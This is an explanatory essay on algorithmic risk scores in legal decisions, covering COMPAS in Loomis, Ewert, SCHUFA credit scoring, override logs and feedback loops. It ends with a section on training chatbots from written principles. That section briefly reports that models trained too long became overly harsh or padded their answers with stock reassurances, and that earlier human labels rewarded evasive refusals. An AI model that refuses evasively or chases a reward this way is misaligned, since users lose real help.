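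An advisory score preserves the most discretion. It worked well in Colorado, where staff had information that the model lacked and discussed each case. But it does little to make decision-makers agree with one another. If the Harris County magistrates received an advisory score, for example, the strict ones could remain as strict as before.

A rebuttable presumption sets the result unless someone justifies a departure. Its effect depends largely on how hard it is to depart, which can differ by direction. In Allegheny, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one. That makes sense if the county considers a missed case of abuse much worse than a needless visit. Kentucky's presumption favoured release, but judges could override it by giving a reason, and they did so more often against Black defendants. A presumption can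 therefore produce unequal treatment when its exceptions are applied unequally. Requiring a second person's approval or a specific stated fact might help.

Mandatory action makes decisions consistent. It is the only one of the four designs in which an examiner's judgment can neither help nor harm Ana or Ben, but it decides both cases wrongly. An agency can defend it where people rarely know anything important that the model lacks and the label is close to what matters legally. The blood-alcohol limit nearly meets both conditions, but child protection does not. In Colorado, a mandatory cutoff would have added little once the teams could see the score.

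If a score may only be used in the person's favour, a low score guarantees the better outcome and a high score has no effect. A rule barring police from weapon stops that are very unlikely to find a weapon would work this way. The design suits decisions in which the state must justify using force or taking away someone's liberty. It suits the licensing agency less well, because Ben would keep driving.

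Such a design can also fail if officials see the high scores. Virginia's tool was meant to keep people out of prison, yet sentences grew longer for people with high scores. A judge who knows that a defendant didn't qualify for diversion may treat that as a warning. The software should display nothing when a score is above the cutoff, although a judge who expects a recommendation could still draw conclusions from a blank screen. Reviewers should also check who gets the guarantee, because fewer young defendants will qualify if the model adds points for youth.

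### What an override log should record

An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 30% may mean that the model is poor or that staff are careless, and a rate of 1% may mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. A reviewer needs a record of every decision, including those that followed the score, to compare with the overrides.

The log should contain the score and recommendation as they appeared on the screen, the model version, the final decision, and the names of the people who made and approved it. The displayed score matters because agencies often recalculate old scores. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues used the marks staff saw and found that staff declined to investigate 34% of the reports marked for mandatory investigation. Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores and a somewhat different set of cases, and put the figure at 21%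 of children. A reviewer with only one of these figures could easily misjudge how much the staff relied on the tool.

It also helps to record what the person was inclined to decide before they saw the score. Allegheny's caseworkers already make a recommendation before they run the tool. If the log includes that recommendation, a reviewer can separate the cases in which the score changed someone's mind from those in which the person already agreed with it.

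Each override needs a specific reason. "Public safety" or "professional judgment" is not useful, because it fits every case. The reviewer should be able to sort the reasons into types. Some correct an error in the data, such as an arrest that belongs to somebody else. Others rely on a fact that the model lacks, like the defendant in Harris County who missed court because he was in custody. Still others reflect a different goal, such as leniency towards the young. The agency should respond to each type differently. It can correct errors in the data and consider adding a fact that keeps coming up, but if judges keep overriding the score because of youth, it has to decide whether the law allows them to.

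The reviewer should then compare overrides in each direction among people with the same score. Suppose a tool recommends release for 500 Black and 500 white defendants at the same risk level, and judges jail 75 of the Black defendants and 25 of the white ones. The overall override rate is 10%, but it is 15% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The judges may have known about threats or pending charges that the tool missed. If they wrote those facts down, the reviewer can check them against the files and see whether judges released white defendants despite similar facts. Comparing each judge's override rates by race would show whether a few judges account for most of the gap.

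Finally, the agency should link the log to later outcomes, preferably including some it does not control, such as hospital visits. This information is always incomplete. If a judge jails someone against the tool's advice, for example, nobody can observe what that person would have done if free. But the outcomes can still be useful to decision-makers. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or left alone, so they had little chance to find out which of their overrides were mistakes.

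## Giving reasons, hearing challenges and revising the standard

An override log helps an agency and its reviewers, but the person with the score never sees it. Someone who loses in court under an open standard can usually learn the judge's reasons and appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the ruling changes how judges decide later similar cases. An agency that replaces a standard with a cutoff has to find another way to give reasons, hear challenges and revise the standard, or do without them.

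### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), officials prepared a report for the sentencing judge and attached a COMPAS assessment. The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Each score comes from comparing the defendant with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three.

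The Department of Corrections had warned in the same report that the scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence," but the prosecutor cited them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, also mentioning the seriousness of the crime and his record on supervision. The sentences totaled 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision.

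Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not check his scores because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the inputs, since the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could dispute any of them. The court added that he could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong, and that he had seen all the information about them that the judge had.

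This reply is weak because a defendant who finds that the report lists 12 arrests instead of 10 cannot tell whether the mistake raised his score by four points or by none. If he and the judge saw the same page, the judge could not check the calculation either. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought being a man counted as a sign of risk, while the state thought the tool only compared men with other men. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available." The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

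Loomis also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, but the scores described groups. The court agreed that this would be a problem if a score determined the sentence. It quoted the Department of Corrections' example of someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision. That person will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record.

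The court let judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

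- Northpointe has kept secret how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
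- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply, because deciding whether someone can live safely in the community is a large part of deciding whether to imprison them. They are also hard to enforce. Loomis lost largely because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, a claim nobody can test. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider a score but not rely on it, which is also hard to test. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would help more, since an appeal court can find fault with an explanation but not with an unstated degree of reliance.

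### Influential features and legal reasons

Even if Northpointe had published its formula and the report had listed the facts that raised Loomis's scores most, the judge would still have needed a reason for the sentence. In Wisconsin, a judge misuses the power to sentence if the decision lacks "an explained judicial reasoning process," and such a list would explain only how the scores were produced.

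Ana, the driver who scored 60% because of several crashes, has since had cataract surgery. The licensing agency's software might list three crashes in three years, her annual mileage and her age as the main features. An examiner who suspended her might write: "In all three crashes you hit a car coming from the side. The surgeon's letter shows that you can now read a number plate, but it doesn't mention your side vision. Until a test shows that this has improved, you remain a danger to others."

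The examiner connects the crashes to danger, which is what the statute is about, and answers the argument that Ana would make. Ana can respond by taking a side-vision test. The examiner has also made a commitment, because another driver who passes that test after surgery can now ask for the same treatment. With the feature list, Ana can dispute only her mileage, age and crashes, all of which are correct.

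Even an insincere written reason is useful to the person affected, who can show that it is wrong or that the same official ignored it in the next case. Some people would object that judges and examiners often decide by instinct and write the reasons later, whereas a feature list can at least describe the calculation accurately. That is a fair criticism of written reasons as evidence of what someone was thinking.

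### Who has to show that a tool works

A defendant who knows the whole formula may still be unable to show that it works badly for people like him. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with this problem in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. The results had influenced decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole. The developers had tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

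Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged that the question was open and said it would get an outside opinion, but it never did. At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that cultural bias was likely, though he could not say whether it was slight or severe. An appeal court ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results.

The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. Ewert therefore had to prove only that the service had not taken such steps. The court found that it had not, because it had known of credible doubts about the tools for years and done no research. To keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The government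 had defended the tools as objective but argued that no statistical score could be called "accurate" or "inaccurate." The court answered that if the tools were useful because scientists could validate them, the service had even more reason to check them.

This division of work is sensible because testing a tool on Indigenous prisoners requires the scores and later records of many of them, which the prison service has and a single prisoner does not. Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population either, but its court required only a warning. The Canadian judges were applying a statute about accuracy, although the two dissenters thought it covered only factual records such as a prisoner's age and convictions.

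Ewert did not gain much personally. His constitutional claims failed because he lacked evidence that the service had not collected. To win on equality, for example, he would have had to show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The court declared, 18 years after his first complaint, that the service had broken the law. But it left every decision about him in place, so he would have to challenge each one separately.

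### When the score is itself the decision

Loomis and Ewert could at least argue with the officials who had used their scores. A credit applicant often cannot, because one company calculates the score and another turns the applicant down. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

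EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Under a narrower reading, the loan applicant, OQ, could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. An agency in SCHUFA's position now needs a legal basis for automated decisions, and the person scored must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

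This test depends on what happens to people with low scores, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted a judge's account of his own reasoning. An agency can apply the test using its override log. If staff depart from the recommendation in 1% of cases, the score in practice determines the decision, even if a person signs the letter. The answer is much less clear if staff follow the recommendation two-thirds of the time, as Allegheny's did with the reports marked for mandatory investigation.

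A later case settled what explanation people can demand. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data were used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may help, but handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Under that rule, somebody outside Northpointe would have examined the COMPAS formula.

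### Published formulas and unexplained impressions

Comparing every score with an ideal judge is misleading. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin complained that officials often leave questions such as how long to supervise someone to "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice." A defendant can hardly contest a judge's feeling that he is dangerous. If a state publishes a list of factors and points, his lawyer can check the arithmetic and an outside researcher can test the predictions.

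Counsel Stack's *People v. Finney* reports a case from New York, where courts use a points system to classify people convicted of sex offences. A court had given a man 30 points for an earlier violent felony. On appeal, the prosecution conceded that this was a mistake, because he was convicted of that felony only after he committed the sex offence. A published rule had made the mistake plain to both sides, although the appeal court still upheld his classification. Publishing a formula may not reduce its accuracy much. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

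SCHUFA has since adopted a published formula. It says the new score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up the points for twelve criteria, so that people can see how each one counts. According to PwC Legal, the old method used about 250 pieces of data, and the new one gives a person with no payment problems 264 points for that alone.

Complaints continued. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The centres picked out striking cases, so these do not show how common the problems are. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored 695. Another, who objected to losing points over where he lived, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA could presumably answer that people who have moved recently miss more payments. That would explain the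 lost points but give him no reason to believe that he will miss a payment. A third customer asked SCHUFA to review his score, and says it replied only that the score was correct and could not be changed.

A published formula is easier to challenge than an unexplained impression, but only on some points. People can correct errors in the data and the arithmetic and criticise the criteria in public, but they can't get an exception for a fact outside the twelve criteria unless somebody has the power to grant one. vzbv asks for a hardship procedure to allow such exceptions, and doubts that a new German scoring law, which takes effect in November 2026, will solve the problems in practice.

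### Precedent and retraining

Suppose Ana passes the side-vision test and appeals. The tribunal returns her licence and rules that crashes caused by an eye condition do not count once surgery has corrected it. Other drivers can now cite her case, and an examiner must either follow it or explain why the new case is different. The tribunal's reason also helps show how far the ruling extends. It might cover a driver whose blackouts have stopped with treatment, but not one who has merely bought a safer car.

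A model learns from Ana differently. If she drives for two years without a crash, she enters the next training set as a driver with three past crashes and none since. No feature records her surgery, so training can only reduce the weight on past crashes very slightly. That lowers the scores of all drivers with crashes, including those who still cannot see well. If she had lost her appeal and stopped driving, there would be no outcome to learn from.

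The result is worse if the developers use examiners' past verdicts as the label, because Ana's suspension then counts as a correct decision. Courts stop following a judgment once a higher court reverses it, but the reversed decision stays in a database until somebody edits the record.

Precedent has weaknesses too. It develops only when someone can afford to appeal, and a bad ruling may last for decades. Judges who review police searches mostly see cases in which the police found something, and these aren't representative of all searches. Retraining can draw on thousands of cases that nobody took to court. Developers can also read the reasons for overrides and add a feature for eye surgery, but then it is a person who has found the principle in Ana's case.

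A new model can also change everyone's position at once, without a hard case to prompt the change or a stated reason for it. One person in vzbv's report said his rating rose under SCHUFA's old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one.

### How a score can create its own evidence

Retraining can go wrong even if every record is true. Suppose that a benefits agency can check 400 files a year for overpayments. It has 1,000 claimants in East and 1,000 in West, and 100 in each district receive too much. A check always finds an overpayment if there is one. (The example and its figures are invented.)

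| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claimants who receive too much | 100 | 100 |
| Files checked in year 1 | 220 | 180 |
| Overpayments found in year 1 | 22 | 18 |
| Files checked in year 2 | 400 | 0 |
| Overpayments found in year 2 | 40 | 0 |

In the first year, staff happen to check slightly more files in East. The developers then train a model on the results, using a recorded overpayment as the label and counting every unchecked file as correct. The model gives claimants in East a score of 2.2% and those in West 1.8%. The agency sets its cutoff at 2%, so in the second year it makes all 400 checks in East and finds 40 overpayments. After the developers retrain the model on that year's records, the scores are 4% for East and 0% for West.

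A reviewer comparing the scores with the records would find that every known overpayment went to someone who scored above the cutoff. The model would seem to have no false negatives, even though 100 people in West are still being overpaid. SyRI, the Dutch fraud system, posed a similar risk because officials used it only in what they called problem districts.

The developers could have avoided the first mistake by counting only the files that staff had checked, since in both districts 10% of those contained an overpayment. Allegheny's developers did something similar when they trained their model only on families the county had investigated. But by the second year nobody is checking files in West, so there is nothing to count. The agency has to keep checking some randomly chosen files below the cutoff, even though their low scores make each check look like a waste of time.

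### New York's sex-offender instrument

A score that nobody retrains avoids this loop, but it can outlast the research behind it. In 1996, New York introduced its Risk Assessment Instrument for people convicted of sex offences. It assigns points for 15 factors, and a judge decides the person's risk level after a hearing. McCormack and Lambright report in *Junk Science Has Stripped Thousands of New Yorkers of Their Freedom* that up to 70 points means low risk and 110 or more means high risk. People at the highest level may not live within 1,000 feet of a school, and some have stayed in prison past their release dates because they could not find legal housing.

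McCormack and Lambright, who work for the New York Civil Liberties Union, say that only six of the instrument's 15 factors are generally linked to reoffending. Some of the research behind the instrument is 50 years old, and the most important studies appeared after it was introduced. The one time researchers examined how well it predicts reoffending, it did about as well as chance. Both writers oppose the instrument, and their statement that the state has not updated it since 1996 needs some qualification, since courts cite guidelines dated 2006.

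The instrument is still in force. FindLaw's *People of State of New York v. Eliseo Perez* (2026) records an appeal court upholding a medium-risk level for a man with 75 points. In May 2026 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against two men who had offended before they were 20 and wanted judges to treat their youth as a reason for a lower level. Judges may go below the level indicated by the points only for a mitigating factor that the instrument does not adequately take into account. The instrument already counts youth, but as a reason to add ten points, which moves someone with 65 points from other factors from low to medium risk. According to New York Appellate Digest's *The SORA Risk-Level Guidelines Consider a Sex Offender's Youth (Under 20)*, the court's position is that only the legislature can change this.

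The ten points may well be justified, since age at first sex crime is one of the six factors that McCormack and Lambright accept. But the same reasoning would probably also defeat a defendant's objection to points for one of the other nine factors. Once a factor is in the instrument, a judge has little room to treat it differently in light of better research.

Courts have kept some flexibility for unusual cases. Daily Record's *Court of Appeals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the same court held that an atypical criminal history can justify a higher level, although the instrument already gives points for criminal history. Case law therefore continues to develop, but it does not change the instrument's points. A state senate bill would require a scientifically validated instrument and periodic checks that it still works. BillTrack50's *NY S03201* (2025) lists the bill as in committee in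 January 2026.

### What a notice would have to contain

People can use these protections only if they know about the score in time to respond. New York Appellate Digest's *The SORA Hearing Judge Should Not Have Granted an Upward Departure* reports a case in which a judge raised someone's level because of information that was neither in the instrument nor raised by the prosecution at the hearing. A New York appeal court found that this violated due process. An agency should therefore send its notice before the decision takes effect, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The table shows what Ana's notice would have to contain.

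| Content | Ana's notice |
|---|---|
| Proposed decision and legal standard | Suspension, because the agency considers her "an unreasonable danger to others" |
| What the score predicts | An injury crash in police records within 24 months |
| Score, cutoff and error rate | 60%, with a cutoff of 20%; of 50 drivers with this score, 30 crashed and 20 did not |
| Facts used and their sources | Three crashes (police), annual mileage (insurer), age (licence record) |
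| What would have changed the result | With no crashes in the past three years, her score would have been 10% |
| Relevant facts the model lacks | Eyesight and medical treatment |
| Evidence that the model works for people like her | Date and results of the last test on drivers of her age |
| Reason for the decision | The examiner's explanation, including a response to the surgery |
| How to challenge it | The deadline, how to submit evidence, and the name of an official who can set the score aside |

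Software could fill in most of these rows, but the examiner has to write the reason. If the examiner can write only that the score was above the cutoff, the agency's only reason is the cutoff itself. The agency should tell Ana this so that she can challenge the cutoff instead of looking for a mistake in her file.

If Ana wins, the agency should correct her record before anyone uses it to train the next model. It should also publish the ruling without her name, so that other drivers who have had eye surgery can cite it.

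## Training AI models on written principles

None of the models described so far received the legal standard in words. Developers chose a label, such as a child's removal from home, and the model learned to predict it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can process the written standard. Its developers can write "avoid harm" in an AI constitution, a set of written principles, and use that text to train the model. Training still requires numbers, even when it starts from written principles instead of a label. A person or a model has to produce those numbers by applying the principles to particular answers.

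### From a principle to a reward

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known method, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything, and wanted to make it harmless without asking people to label harmful answers.

The process starts with a request meant to provoke a bad answer, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to critique its answer by identifying ways in which it was harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. Next they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against hacking the wifi. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000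 requests, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. Then they trained a new model to imitate the revised answers.

Up to this point, "harmful" still works much like a legal standard. The model applies it to one answer and writes a critique giving a reason that a person could read and dispute. But Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models' revisions were nearly as harmless without them. The new model is then trained only on the requests and the revised answers, not on the critiques.

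The next stage turns the principle into a number. The new model writes two answers to each request. A separate model reads the conversation, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and picks A or B. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter as well as which was higher. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 42% and B a probability of 18%, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing A's 42% by the 60% total gives A a score of 0.70 for this pair of answers.

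The researchers used these numbers as labels, together with about 135,000 human comparisons of which answer was more helpful, to train a preference model. A preference model gives any answer a single score, *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that people or models prefer A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

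A has to score about 0.85 more than B to match a label of 70%. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training uses the scores as rewards to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

A comparison shows which answer is less harmful but not whether either is acceptable. A driver who has taken reasonable care has met the legal standard and gains nothing by taking more, but a reward has no such stopping point. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their models became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative requests.

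Each comparison also uses only one principle, so the model never has to weigh two that conflict. The balance between them depends on how often each is used. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 16 principles are similar. If five discourage giving offence and only one encourages frankness, avoiding offence influences five times as many labels, although nobody decided it was five times as important.

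When the researchers had the model reason in writing before it chose an answer, the probabilities it produced were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Training on these probabilities made the chatbot's answers extreme, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A verdict of 99%, for example, counted as 60%. They chose this range because it worked better than the alternatives they tried, and nothing in the principles implies it.

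Raters judged chatbots trained with this method less harmful than chatbots trained on human labels, and the new chatbots almost never gave evasive refusals. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told these raters to prefer an explanation to an evasion, while the people who supplied the older labels had tended to reward evasion. Bai and colleagues also argue, convincingly, that a short list of principles is more transparent than tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can read and summarise. But readers cannot tell from the list how the model that compares the answers interprets it.

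### Five judges and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models interpret such principles. The researchers took 56 rules for choosing between two answers from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and reworded them as requirements. For example, an instruction to choose the answer that most supports freedom and equality became a rule that an answer must support them. Five openly available language models then judged, yes or no, whether a chatbot's answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

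For 20 of the 56 rules, the five judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed in 94% of conversations about a rule that answers must clearly recognise a right to universal equality, and in 86% about a rule that answers must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. They disagreed in 24% even about the rule on opposing torture and cruelty, which was among the rules with the least disagreement.

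Unanimity is a demanding test. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual reading only 13% of the time, they would still be unanimous in only about half of all cases (0.87⁵). He and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the judges split, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

Here *p* is the share of judges who gave a given verdict, and the sum covers both verdicts. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. If four say yes and one says no, it is −(0.8 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.2), or about 0.72. A split of three to two gives about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split.

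The average for the equality rule was 0.81. Together with the 94% figure, this implies the judges split three to two in slightly more than half of the conversations, so a single eccentric judge cannot explain the disagreement.

The rewording probably explains some of the disagreement. A model can usually say which of two answers does more for equality, even if neither does much, but it is much harder to say whether a recipe for soup "clearly" recognises a right to universal equality. One judge may decide that the recipe breaks the rule because it never mentions equality, while another decides that it complies because the rule is irrelevant to soup. The judges had to answer yes or no, and He and colleagues point out that constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a principle applies. Their figures show that capable models can read one short English sentence very differently, but because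 of the rewording, they do not show how inconsistent the labels were in Anthropic's own training.

The researchers also tested how the judges interpret rules without instructions on interpretation. They had each judge apply every rule narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its words, and broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the judge's verdict without instructions. On average, all five judges matched the broad reading more often, but most matched the narrow one more often for a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. If a developer doesn't specify how to interpret a rule, the model's default interpretation applies, and switching to another model may change it.

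### Instructing the judges and rewriting the rules

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. Courts limit their own freedom in reading statutes by following conventions called canons. Under one canon, they treat anything a text does not cover as outside the rule. Under another, they favour readings that make the text's parts compatible. The researchers turned such canons, and the narrow and broad approaches, into 12 instructions. The panel judged 5,000 conversations using one instruction at a time, for the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table shows the average entropy.

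| Rule for the answer | No instruction | Most helpful instruction | Least helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but a good deal remained, and no instruction was best for every rule. Treating a rule's list as complete worked best for equality and human control, made no difference for caution, and was the least helpful for assumptions about the user. A developer could pick the instruction that most reduces disagreement for each rule. But a court that reads a statute narrowly is supposed to have a reason to think that reading is correct, and five judges agreeing on it would not be such a reason.

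The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as an agency does when it issues regulations under a vague statute. This experiment used a different set of five rules and a different panel, in which a single model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, it wrote ten candidates per round and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In the other, it learned from a reward that depended 80% on agreement and 20% on how little the text had changed. The table shows the best results, again measured by entropy.

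| Original rule for the answer | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
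| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The researchers asked seven people whether each rewrite had substantially changed the meaning. A majority thought the rewrites in the table had not. The version that simply kept the candidate with the least disagreement did much worse, and only one of its five rewrites was judged by a majority to have kept the meaning. This version turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

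### When agreement comes from a narrower rule

Three of the rewrites in the table replace a duty to do something with a ban on doing something. Under the original rule about torture, a neutral account of medieval interrogation may be a violation because it does not oppose what it describes. The new rule bans promoting torture, so it allows that account and nearly every ordinary conversation. Much of the new agreement may come from this change, because the judges now have little to decide, and a rule that every answer clearly satisfied would reduce the entropy to zero.

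The two rules about humanity are more puzzling, because "prioritise actions that reduce" a risk is hardly clearer than "minimise" it. The judges may now agree that the soup recipe violates the rule, because it does not prioritise reducing the risk. Entropy would not show this, since it is zero both when every judge passes an answer and when every judge fails it. Rewarding small changes to the text offers little protection either, because the reward counts characters, and inserting "not" can reverse a rule's meaning by adding only a few.

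A narrower rule can still be the better one. Someone who wants help with a history essay probably doesn't want a denunciation of torture in every paragraph. But the procedure picks wordings because judges agree about them, so someone still has to decide whether the new rule is the one they want. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended, and they write that people should review the result.

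A better test would be to have the people who wrote a rule decide a sample of conversations themselves, then check whether the judges' verdicts come closer to theirs after the rewrite. The experiments also measured only the verdicts. No chatbot was trained on the rewritten rules, so the experiments don't show whether one would behave better.

### How people and models balance principles

Human annotators, who compare answers for training, have much the same freedom as the judge models. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom "alignment discretion" and borrow their account of it from legal theory. They examined two public collections of human comparisons, from Anthropic and Peking University, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles.

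The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. For example, if a user asks about a headache, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. The annotator has to choose, and the record contains only that choice. In the other pairs, either no principle favoured one answer over the other, or all the principles that did favoured the same answer.

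Even when the principles favoured the same answer, the annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's collection and 14.4% of the time in the other collection. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too harsh. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely told its annotators to rely on their own intuitions. Some of the choices may also reflect disagreement with GPT-4o, which had judged which answer each principle favoured. When GPT-4o took the annotators' place, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but this compared its choices with its own judgments of what the principles favoured.

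Their evidence about training is more worrying. They used the conflicts to work out how each annotator ranked the principles, then measured the share of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from the humans. Random rankings would give about 50%. For two preference models that they trained on Anthropic's collection, the figure was 14% and 21%, so these models had learned the human balance fairly well. But for the chatbots trained with those preference models, it was 71% and 44%, slightly worse than before the training. The researchers measured this by asking the chatbots to choose between two answers, and a chatbot may balance principles differently when it writes its own. Even so, a developer should not assume that a chatbot has learned the same balance as its preference model.

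### Fixed prohibitions and matters of judgment

Developers can leave less to interpretation by fixing some prohibitions in advance. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long new constitution for Claude, replacing what The Decoder called "basically a list of individual principles". Most of the new document sets out considerations for Claude to weigh, but it also contains a few "hard constraints", which absolutely prohibit certain high-stakes behaviour.

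Anthropic says fixed rules make a model's behaviour more "predictable, transparent, and testable", but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated or when a model follows them too rigidly. A model that understands the purpose of a principle should be able to apply it to new situations. Hart and Kaplow gave similar reasons for choosing between rules and standards. In its constitution, Anthropic compares relying on a model's judgment to trusting experienced senior professionals to use theirs instead of a checklist. But senior professionals also have colleagues who review their work and clients who can complain, so the trust does not rest on experience alone.

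OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) organises its instructions by who has the authority to change them. Its "chain of command" puts OpenAI first, then the developers who build products with its models, then users. A model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever anyone says, but the default policy against abuse should usually give way when a user asks for a mocking roast. Most of the Spec consists of such defaults, which developers and users can override. The aim is to give them as much freedom as possible within a few fixed safety limits.

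Anthropic's document separates what Claude must never do from what it should weigh, which is close to the distinction between a rule and a standard, while OpenAI's separates what users can change from what they cannot. OpenAI's distinction does not match the one between rules and standards, because a default can be as precise as a speed limit and a limit that nobody may override can still contain an open term such as "serious harm". Anthropic's hard constraints also have some open texture, since a model has to recognise that a request falls under one before it can refuse.

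He et al. criticize AI constitutions for lacking the records of debate that help courts interpret statutes. Anthropic partly addresses this in its new constitution by explaining its reasoning. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says that many of the principles are broad, but that the definitions, examples and ranked priorities give concrete help in applying them. The judges' disagreement over the 56 rules concerned the older list, so it may overstate the problem for a document like the new constitution.

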